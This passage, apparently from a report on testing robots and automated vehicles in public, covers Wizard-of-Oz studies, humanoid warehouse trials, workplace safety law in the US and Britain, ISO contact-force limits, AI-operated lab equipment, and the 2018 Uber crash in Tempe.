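Still, the method lets researchers study reactions to a machine that nobody can build yet, and a person watching the crowd is probably safer than unfinished navigation software. Thunberg, Gamboa and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz*, describe the method as common in research on how people interact with robots. *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) argues that designers should not have to stop making prototypes because some of the public might mistake them for finished products. In a plaza the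 mistake usually does little harm, since someone who throws a coffee cup into a barrel loses nothing by thinking it steers itself.

The harm is greater when the false belief affects what people do. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) finds no standard practice for such studies and warns that people who misjudge what robots can do may lose trust when later ones disappoint them. The effect was more immediate in the Sydney study, where hidden researchers drove the robot up to a puddle full of leaves, made it look unsure whether to continue, and had it ask for help. Four people said they helped because this would train the robot's algorithm, and another worried that somebody's delivery would be late. They lost only a minute or two, but they helped for reasons the researchers had made up, since there was no delivery and a researcher was driving. The interviewees later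 received a printed information sheet, but nobody explained the hidden control to them in person.

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* found that people wanted to know who had put the robots there and why, and that the answer would change how they behaved. This is the strongest reason for telling them, because informed consent depends on the facts that would affect a person's decision. An experimenter can also take it as a reason for secrecy, since telling people would change the results.

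Delayed notice would have been a partial solution. The team let the press in only on the last day, when publicity could no longer affect the results. It could have put up a sign with contact details that day too, so that regulars could learn what had happened and ask about their footage, though most tourists would have missed it.

### The ghost driver

The stakes were higher in an earlier study because it hid a car's driver, whom pedestrians watch to stay safe. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues made a Volkswagen e-Golf on Stanford's campus look driverless. The driver wore a car seat costume of wire mesh and papier-mâché, looked out through thin black fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car also had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". California required a human operator in the driver's seat at the time, so the team could not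 legally have used a car without one.

The car waited near a crossing where pedestrians had the right of way. A colleague radioed the driver when somebody was coming, so that the car arrived just as they were about to cross. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second day, he approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved off again as the pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers wanted to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection.

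The researchers filmed 67 people, including 18 at a traffic circle where the researchers studied cyclists, and interviewed 30. Twenty-six of those interviewed thought the car was driving itself. Most people crossed normally, but two, both on the second day, looked for a driver and then walked around the car.

Stanford's research compliance office approved the procedure. The researchers told nobody about the filming beforehand, on the grounds that the area was open to the public. They explained the study only to people who stopped to talk, and the cyclists were going too fast to stop safely. The team showed footage of people in meetings and publications only if they agreed, but analysed all of it, including footage of anyone who refused.

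The driver had practised the route in his costume without pedestrians around, and a trained human was surely safer than a prototype driverless car in 2015. But the paper quotes official US advice that pedestrians should make eye contact with drivers. The costume made this impossible, and on the second day the car's movements were also misleading. A review board could perhaps call the risk minimal because careless drivers do the same thing every day, but doing it on purpose, with a car that can kill, is different. The first day's driving seems defensible, but the second day's should have been done on a closed course with volunteers.

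### People who merely happen to be there

Robotics researchers know much less about bystanders than about users. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, notes that the usual models of technology acceptance assume that people intend to use the technology. Someone who passes a robot on the way to the station has only a few seconds to form an impression. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, cites earlier evidence that robots change the behaviour even of people who don't use them.

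As in the airport study, a lack of protest is weak evidence of agreement. Bu and colleagues advise interviewers to look out for people who quietly avoid a robot, because leaving them out biases the results. Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed their robot and moved on, all of whom would have looked indifferent from a distance. Nine hadn't realised that the robot needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in difficulty but left it alone, five of them because they thought it belonged to someone else.

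### The 2026 checklist

Until recently, each team had to work out such matters for itself. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) collects what researchers learned from their own deployments, including their failures. The authors, who had 42 years of combined experience deploying robots in North America and Europe, merged their lists into 48 topic cards. They sorted the cards by stage (before, during and after a deployment) and by whether they concerned the robot, the people in the study or the public site. They revised the cards after hour-long interviews with six other researchers. Anyone can adapt the checklist on a website and download it.

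Under the checklist, researchers should plan early how to ask for consent and have plans for protecting and storing data. They should put up signs about data protection, check during the study that the signs are visible, and move them if not. They should blur faces before transferring the video files. The public should be able to contact the team, for example to have their data deleted. The robot's handlers should have answers ready for common questions, such as what the robot is doing.

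Liang and colleagues describe researchers as guests in other people's space. Under the checklist, researchers should get approval from the site's authorities, keep emergency exits clear and stay in touch with people who work there, such as janitors and security guards. They should also inform the public before and during the deployment and report the results afterwards. The New York team had good relations with the site managers but would have fallen short on signs.

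The checklist is voluntary, and Liang and colleagues say that not every item will suit every study. It also allows some concealment. The prepared answers are partly meant to avoid distorting the experiment, and one of the six researchers added a reminder to prepare a cover story for the eye-tracking equipment. The paper gives no guidance on when a study is too risky to run without consent, or on what to do if an honest sign would ruin it. The team consulted only researchers, so the checklist covers problems as seen by people who run robots. Bystanders, such as a commuter from the traffic island, might have added a card about where not to put the robots.

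## Robot trials in workplaces

Someone who works beside a robot on trial has firmer protection than the people in the New York plazas, who had to rely on the researchers' good sense. Employers must keep their workplaces safe regardless of what their staff have agreed to. But this duty is hard to apply to a machine with no accident history, and in the US it covers few people outside the employer's workforce.

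Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually two legs, are a hard case for these rules because they are heavy, they can fall over, and companies want them to work in buildings designed for people.

### Humanoids in warehouses and factories

One of the best-documented trials began in late 2023, when the logistics company GXO tested Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility. GXO signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic boxes from wheeled robots onto conveyors, and it has moved more than 100,000 of them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours and now operate at nine customer sites, including a Toyota factory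 in Canada.

All these robots had to work behind barriers. A barrier nearly solves the problem of consent, because a worker who stays outside it faces little risk from the robot. But it takes up space and limits what the robot can do. Agility's chief business officer told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it wants to use without protective walls. Digit 5 is about 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 22.7 kilograms. It has sensors to detect people, gives visible and audible signals before it moves, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The headline in Claims Journal overstates the evidence, though. The first customers will get Digit 5 in 2027, and MoveTheNeedle.news says Agility is still developing safety in shared spaces. In ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside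 humans?*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area.

GXO plans to put the older Digit 4 into two more warehouses in early 2027 and replace it with Digit 5 later. Staff used to a robot behind a wall may then have to work with its successor walking among them. This would be a new test for the staff, even if GXO regards it as an upgrade. Neither news report describes what GXO has told its workers or gives figures for injuries and near misses.

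### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed public allegations about danger to workers concern Figure AI, a California company that tested its Figure 02 humanoid robot at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

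*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) details Gruendel's allegations against Figure. He claims that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He alleges that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He also alleges that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

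Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he received a raise and a favourable review only weeks before his dismissal. In June 2025 he publicly praised Figure's approach to safety, but that post was about the battery. His claims about impact forces should be fairly easy to check against test records, but the reason for his dismissal may be harder to establish. As of early December 2026, no court trial had tested any of his claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

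The lawsuit is about retaliation and wrongful dismissal, so even if Gruendel wins, the court may not decide whether the robots were unsafe. The people who allegedly stood near the robots are not parties to the case. Workplace safety law governs whether Figure owed them better protection.

### The general duty clause

The main US statute is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, although its rules on guarding machinery cover some of the dangers. Where no specific standard applies, it can use the Act's general duty clause. To prove a violation, it must show four things:

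1. A hazard existed in the workplace, and the employer's own employees were exposed to it.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard, or it was obvious.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to remove or substantially reduce it.

Recognition of the hazard is the difficult element for a new machine. An industry usually learns about hazards from accidents, insurance claims and technical standards, and few of these exist for a prototype. For example, nobody in the industry may know that a particular software update makes a robot swing its arm when it stops detecting a box.

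OSHA can partly avoid this problem by defining the hazard more broadly. If it can show that the employer knew a moving robot might strike somebody, it doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw the faulty update. Falling is probably a recognized hazard too. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst explains in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* that his robots balance all the time, "which means they could fall", and that the barrier protects workers if a robot does. The barrier is also evidence that a feasible precaution exists.

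An employer's own records can also prove that it recognized a hazard. After a killer whale killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau in 2010, OSHA cited her employer, SeaWorld, under the general duty clause. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, relying partly on SeaWorld's incident reports and safety procedures. If Gruendel's account is accurate, his written warnings could serve the same purpose in a case against Figure. Awkwardly, this means a company that carefully studies its robot's dangers creates more evidence against itself than one that doesn't.

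California, where Figure has its headquarters, partly corrects this through its own workplace safety programme. Employers there must have a written injury prevention programme and inspect for hazards when they introduce equipment that creates a new one. An employer that failed to inspect would therefore be at fault for that failure. Gruendel alleges that when he joined Figure, it had no formal risk assessment process or system for reporting incidents.

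### Contractors and visitors

The general duty clause protects an employer's own employees, but a warehouse robot may also pass cleaners, lorry drivers and repair technicians who work for other companies. OSHA's 1999 multi-employer policy covers some of these cases. Under it, OSHA may cite an employer that created a hazard, exposed its own workers to it, was responsible for correcting it, or had general control over the site.

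Suppose a robot company leases a humanoid to a warehouse, and the robot injures a contractor's cleaner. The robot company may have created the hazard, the warehouse operator controls the site, and the contractor sent the cleaner there. If the robot lacked a guard that OSHA's machinery rules require, OSHA could cite all three.

The policy is much weaker if OSHA has to rely on the general duty clause. Under its enforcement manual, OSHA normally issues such citations only to companies whose own employees are exposed to the hazard. That could mean citing only the cleaning contractor, which probably knows the least about the robot and may not have recognized the hazard. The robot company might avoid a citation despite knowing the most, unless its own technicians were also exposed.

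The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not cover visitors to a workplace, or families in homes where companies test household robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in September 2026 Figure announced the results of 420 trials of household tasks in 30 homes where its robots had not trained. OSHA would protect a Figure employee working in one of those homes, but not a child who lived there.

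Reporting duties have a similar limit. A US employer must report an employee's work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospitalization within 24. It doesn't have to report a near miss, such as the alleged punch to the refrigerator. After an injury, workers' compensation usually pays an employee regardless of fault, and in exchange the employee gives up the right to sue the employer. A visitor can sue but generally must prove that somebody was at fault.

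### Britain's duty to everyone else

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers bystanders in workplace robot trials. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it doesn't expose other people to health or safety risks. Those other people include a contractor's cleaner, a visitor and a stranger outside the building.

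The courts have read section 3 broadly. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over cooling towers that exposed people outside to a risk of legionella, a bacterium that can cause severe pneumonia. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill or even that the bacteria had escaped, because a possibility of danger was enough. In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a contractor's employee was badly burned repairing a tank at its plant. The repair was part of Octel's own business, so Octel could not leave safety to the contractor.

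This approach suits robot trials better than the general duty clause. Prosecutors have to show only that there was a risk, not that the industry had recognized the hazard. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Separate regulations require employers to assess risks to both employees and people outside their workforce. Fines can be unlimited, whereas OSHA's maximum for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025.

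Section 3 protects bystanders from danger but gives them little say. An employer generally doesn't have to ask their permission for a test, or tell them about it unless other regulations or the risk require it. An injured person can't sue for a breach of section 3 and has to bring an ordinary negligence claim instead. Even so, section 3 gives the contractor's cleaner nearly the same protection as the warehouse's own staff.

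### Agreeing to the risk, and refusing it

A signed form in which workers accept the risks of a robot trial would not release their employer from its duties in either country. SeaWorld made a similar argument, that its trainers had accepted and controlled their own exposure to the whales. The appeals court rejected it because Congress had placed the duty on the employer, and an employee's acceptance of a risk doesn't remove that duty.

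A warehouse worker may fear that she will lose shifts or be passed over for promotion if she refuses to join a robot trial, so her agreement may not be as voluntary as research ethics requires. She also knows much less about the robot than the company testing it does. Even if she agrees to the trial, the robot could fall on a colleague who hasn't agreed.

The opposing view is that adults should be free to take dangerous jobs. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in his dissent in the SeaWorld case that OSHA should not regulate risks that are part of a sport or show. In 2025 the Labor Department proposed a rule based on that dissent, covering activities such as animal training and motor racing. The argument is weaker for warehouses. Danger may be part of motor racing's appeal to an audience, but a warehouse can move boxes just as well with the robot behind a barrier.

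Workers can sometimes refuse dangerous tasks. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. The US Supreme Court upheld a federal regulation that protects workers from punishment for such a refusal, but only if they reasonably and in good faith fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and lack the time to get help from OSHA. Where possible, they must also have first asked the employer to correct the danger.

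In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who leaves or refuses to return to a place because she reasonably believes there is serious and imminent danger that she can't be expected to avert. It is hard to judge whether danger from a new robot is serious or imminent. If a humanoid sways as it approaches, a worker can't tell whether it is about to fall or just keeping its balance. The manufacturer may know, but the right to leave is of little use to staff unless someone has explained to them how the robot behaves and when it is dangerous.

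### How hard a robot may hit someone

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which contains numerical limits meant to keep contact safe when industrial robots work close to people. The limits are based largely on the onset of pain, so they are well below the level of serious injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz helped set the pressure limits by pressing on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults.

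In 2025 ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and incorporated most of this material. The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because safety depends on the whole task, including whether the robot's arm is carrying a sponge or a knife.

The specification treats a part of the body as a spring with a mass behind it. In a collision, the energy of the robot's movement compresses the spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into the spring, then ½μv² = F²/2k, which gives the highest permissible speed:

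v = F / √(μk)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the person and the robot.

The specification permits up to 140 newtons of force on the chest if the robot traps or presses on a person, and up to 280 newtons in a brief impact from which the person can recoil. It assigns the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective body mass of 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 36 kilograms of moving parts and a two-kilogram load has an effective mass of 20 kilograms.

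μ = 1 / (1/40 + 1/20) ≈ 13.3 kg

v = 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 m/s

The robot arm may move towards someone's chest at just under half a metre per second, which is about a third of walking pace but fast enough for many tasks at a workbench.

A walking humanoid would have to be even slower. If all 129 kilograms of a Digit 5 moved into a person, the same formula would give a limit of about 0.32 metres per second. A humanoid that walks at a useful speed therefore can't rely on gentle contact and has to stop before it reaches anyone. ISO/TS 15066 is stricter for the head, permitting only 130 newtons on the skull and 65 on the face, with no doubling for brief impacts, and it advises designers to avoid such contact altogether.

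### Robots that can fall

The formula assumes that a control system can keep the robot below a chosen speed, but gravity sets the speed of a falling robot. As a rough illustration, if a robot of Digit 5's height toppled from standing like a uniform rod, its top would be moving at nearly four metres per second when it reached 1.3 metres, about the height of an adult's chest. That is about eight times the limit in the example. A real robot would bend its knees or try to catch itself, but a motor failure might prevent that.

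A robot that falls on someone can remain dangerous after the impact if it rests on them. A 129-kilogram robot weighs about 1,270 newtons, so its full weight on a person's chest would exert nine times the force limit for sustained contact. US drone rules address falling more directly by capping the energy that some drones may transfer to a person they hit.

An emergency stop is also more complicated on a robot that has to balance. The operators of the New York trash barrels could stop them safely by cutting power to the motors, because a barrel stands up by itself, but a humanoid without power may collapse. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a stop button that keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling. Workers need to know where the button is and that the robot may keep moving for a moment after somebody presses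 it.

### Standards that are still being written

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for balancing robots in industry. According to the ISO proposal for this standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such machines, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around.

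In June 2026 the new standard was still a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta, which sells robot components and belongs to the working group, reports that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach leaves room for new designs but will work only if somebody can measure the outcomes.

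ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or on a pavement. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a hidden person steers in a Wizard-of-Oz study, although that robot could fall on someone just as easily. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, is to follow.

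In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover safety, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot. An identifier could help an injured bystander find out whose robot it was, if they could read it and look it up. The ministry is also promoting deployment on the scale of 10,000 robots, and these may be in use before most of the standards are ready.

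ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation will bind manufacturers directly. It is due to replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It protects any "exposed person" in a machine's danger zone, employee or not. Manufacturers will need an outside body to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Some may argue that this requirement doesn't cover a system that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, but that exemption doesn't cover a prototype in a customer's warehouse. A separate 2026 EU regulation amends the AI Act, which also affects some machines.

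### AI agents that operate equipment

AI agents can also control machines that other companies built. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the AI company Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard in August 2026. The standard gives agents a common way to operate laboratory and factory equipment, including robotic arms. Each device gets a driver, software that translates the agent's commands. The driver also produces a file describing what the device can do and which safety limits the system will enforce.

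Enforced limits are better than relying on the agent's judgement, which Anthropic acknowledges still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Anthropic's model Claude recognize that errors came from foam in the samples rather than a software bug. Around people, an agent that similarly mistook a blocked robot arm for a software fault might repeat the movement while a technician's hand was in the way. An agent can also write a script that runs equipment faster than it can reason, so the limits have to work even when the agent doesn't notice the problem.

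Anthropic is building safety evaluations with the first users and plans to publish findings when it makes the standard open source. Its announcement discusses safety limits for devices but has no specific provisions for people working near them. A speed limit that protects a robot arm's motors may not prevent the arm from injuring a technician if it hits them in the chest. A laboratory that joins the preview should set limits that protect the people in the room as well as the equipment, and keep a physical stop that works even if the agent or its network connection fails.

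## Uber's fatal road test in Arizona and the rules for testing cars today

Companies can't put a barrier around a car they are testing on a public road, so they usually rely on a safety operator, a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over if the software fails. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber safety operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

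### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop, on a road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median where there was no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

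| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
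| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car lost a little speed towards the end only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

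The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each time it relabeled Herzberg, it had no record of her movement. It also used labels to predict paths. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, so when it labeled her as either, it placed her beside the car's path rather than in it. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

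Uber could easily have foreseen this problem. It trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests. Its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

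Uber had therefore ruled out braking hard when it would only make a collision less severe. After the crash, Uber loosened its limits on braking. By a rough calculation, braking hard within the new limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 20 mph. People are much more likely to survive being hit at the lower speed.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result,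 but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, and begun running the two systems together. It could probably have done this before putting the cars on public roads.

### The safety operator

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On her last trip, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes, and the last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash.

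The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. During road tests, a safety operator may become less vigilant as the software improves, long before it is good enough to drive alone.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the footage. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

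Uber's car kept going when its operator stopped paying attention, unlike the New York trash barrels, which stopped as soon as their operator released a button. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

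### What Arizona required and what residents knew

Uber didn't need a permit to test in Arizona. A 2015 executive order allowed such tests as long as somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber didn't have to submit one because its cars carried an operator.

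The NTSB's report mentions no duty to inform residents under either order, and no notice to people near the route. Some residents probably knew about the tests, since Uber had offered free rides in its test cars until November 2017. But they would have needed to know much more to protect themselves, for example that the cars might not recognise someone crossing between junctions. Herzberg had no home address, so a leaflet sent to every household would not have reached her.

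The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in the state under the same conditions.

### Who was held liable

In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) noted early signs that Uber would not face criminal liability, and it never did. A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that she had found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

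The operator clearly deserved some of the blame, but Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and removed her colleague from the passenger seat. The criminal case punished the person with the least control over how Uber ran its tests. The settlement compensated two of the victim's relatives but produced no public finding about the company, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits.

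The NTSB also listed Herzberg's conduct as a factor. She crossed in front of an approaching car, and a blood test found methamphetamine. Signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet away, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. Borenstein and colleagues warn against making pedestrians mainly responsible for their safety around automated cars, and they criticise the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's advice to pedestrians, "Please be lawful and please be considerate". They are right, because people everywhere cross roads carelessly, and a test on a city street has to allow for that. Pedestrians also don't agree to take part in a test by breaking a traffic rule.

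### Are road users test subjects?

Uber tested its cars partly to discover their faults, and it exposed Herzberg to those faults without asking her. Critics say that companies running such tests enrol the public in an experiment, and some add that testers owe the public something in return. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) acknowledges that public tests raise questions about informed consent and whether people who count as test subjects can opt out. Herzberg was almost certainly not a research subject under the US rules, because Uber was developing its own product at its own expense, but the moral complaint applies whether or not she legally counted as one.

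Defenders of road tests can reply with Steel's point that drivers don't need pedestrians' permission to expose them to a tiny risk. Even learners don't need it, and nobody can opt out of the risk from human drivers. In Senate testimony after the Tempe investigation, the NTSB said that 36,560 people had died on US highways in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error. If road tests lead to safer cars sooner, banning them could cause many more deaths than the tests do.

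This is a good argument against requiring every road user's consent, but it justifies only risks comparable to those of ordinary driving or necessary for the test. Uber's test met neither condition. An ordinary driver who looked at a phone for a third of a trip would be driving dangerously. Uber could also have learned how its software drove without turning off the Volvo's emergency braking or removing the second person. These choices saved Uber engineering work and let it test more cars, but they put people on the streets of Tempe at greater risk.

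The comparison also depends on knowing how dangerous the car is. Borenstein and colleagues quote the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should become illegal once they are. A company testing a prototype doesn't yet know whether its car is safer than a human driver. But it can add enough safeguards that the car and its operator together are about as safe as a careful driver.

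### Permits and reporting in the United States

California has long required permits, and it issues separate ones for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on April 28, 2026, a company must go through these stages in order (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each testing stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Applicants must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) adds that local officials can keep the cars out of certain areas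 during emergencies.

The state can also take permits away. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without an operator. In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended the permits later that month and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.

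Companies must report every year how often the software disengaged or a safety operator took over. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a safety operator. The takeover reports are a doubtful measure of safety because, as the NTSB noted, a company can improve its numbers by letting the software continue where a more cautious company would have a person take over.

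Pennsylvania responded more directly to the Tempe crash. In its 2018 guidance, the state asked companies testing above 25 mph to have either two people in the car or one with enhanced training.

Federal oversight is more limited. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers, and a test car driven by software under human supervision doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 2017 NHTSA invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments. By 2019 only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test with an operator in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them.

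Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes instead. The California State Assembly paper cites 927 reports in 12 months. The reports can reveal patterns, but they come after the crash and don't by themselves show who caused it. In 33 of the 37 incidents that Uber recorded before Herzberg's death, another vehicle hit the test car. In 2025 the US Transportation Department relaxed the reporting rules and widened exemptions from vehicle standards to speed up deployment. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 bill that would set federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority.

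### Britain's trialling code

Britain asks testers for more before a trial begins, though mostly through guidance. *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, a guide by the British transport research company TRL, explains the government's code of practice. Under the code, testers should prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version, inform the government and local authorities, and make sure the emergency services know what to do after an accident. The code also suggests publishing regular reports during the trial.

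A separate British standard, PAS 1881, goes further by calling for an ethics committee's approval before any test that could affect a member of the public, even indirectly. On its face, this would cover someone in Herzberg's position. But TRL interprets the standard as requiring an initial assessment, which may conclude that no committee needs to review the trial. TRL's example, from shortly before the standard appeared, suggests how ethics review can overlook bystanders. Test cars drove through a public area of London in November 2019, and in December passengers rode in them and filled in questionnaires. TRL describes a full ethics review for the passenger phase but none for the first, when pedestrians were already around the cars.

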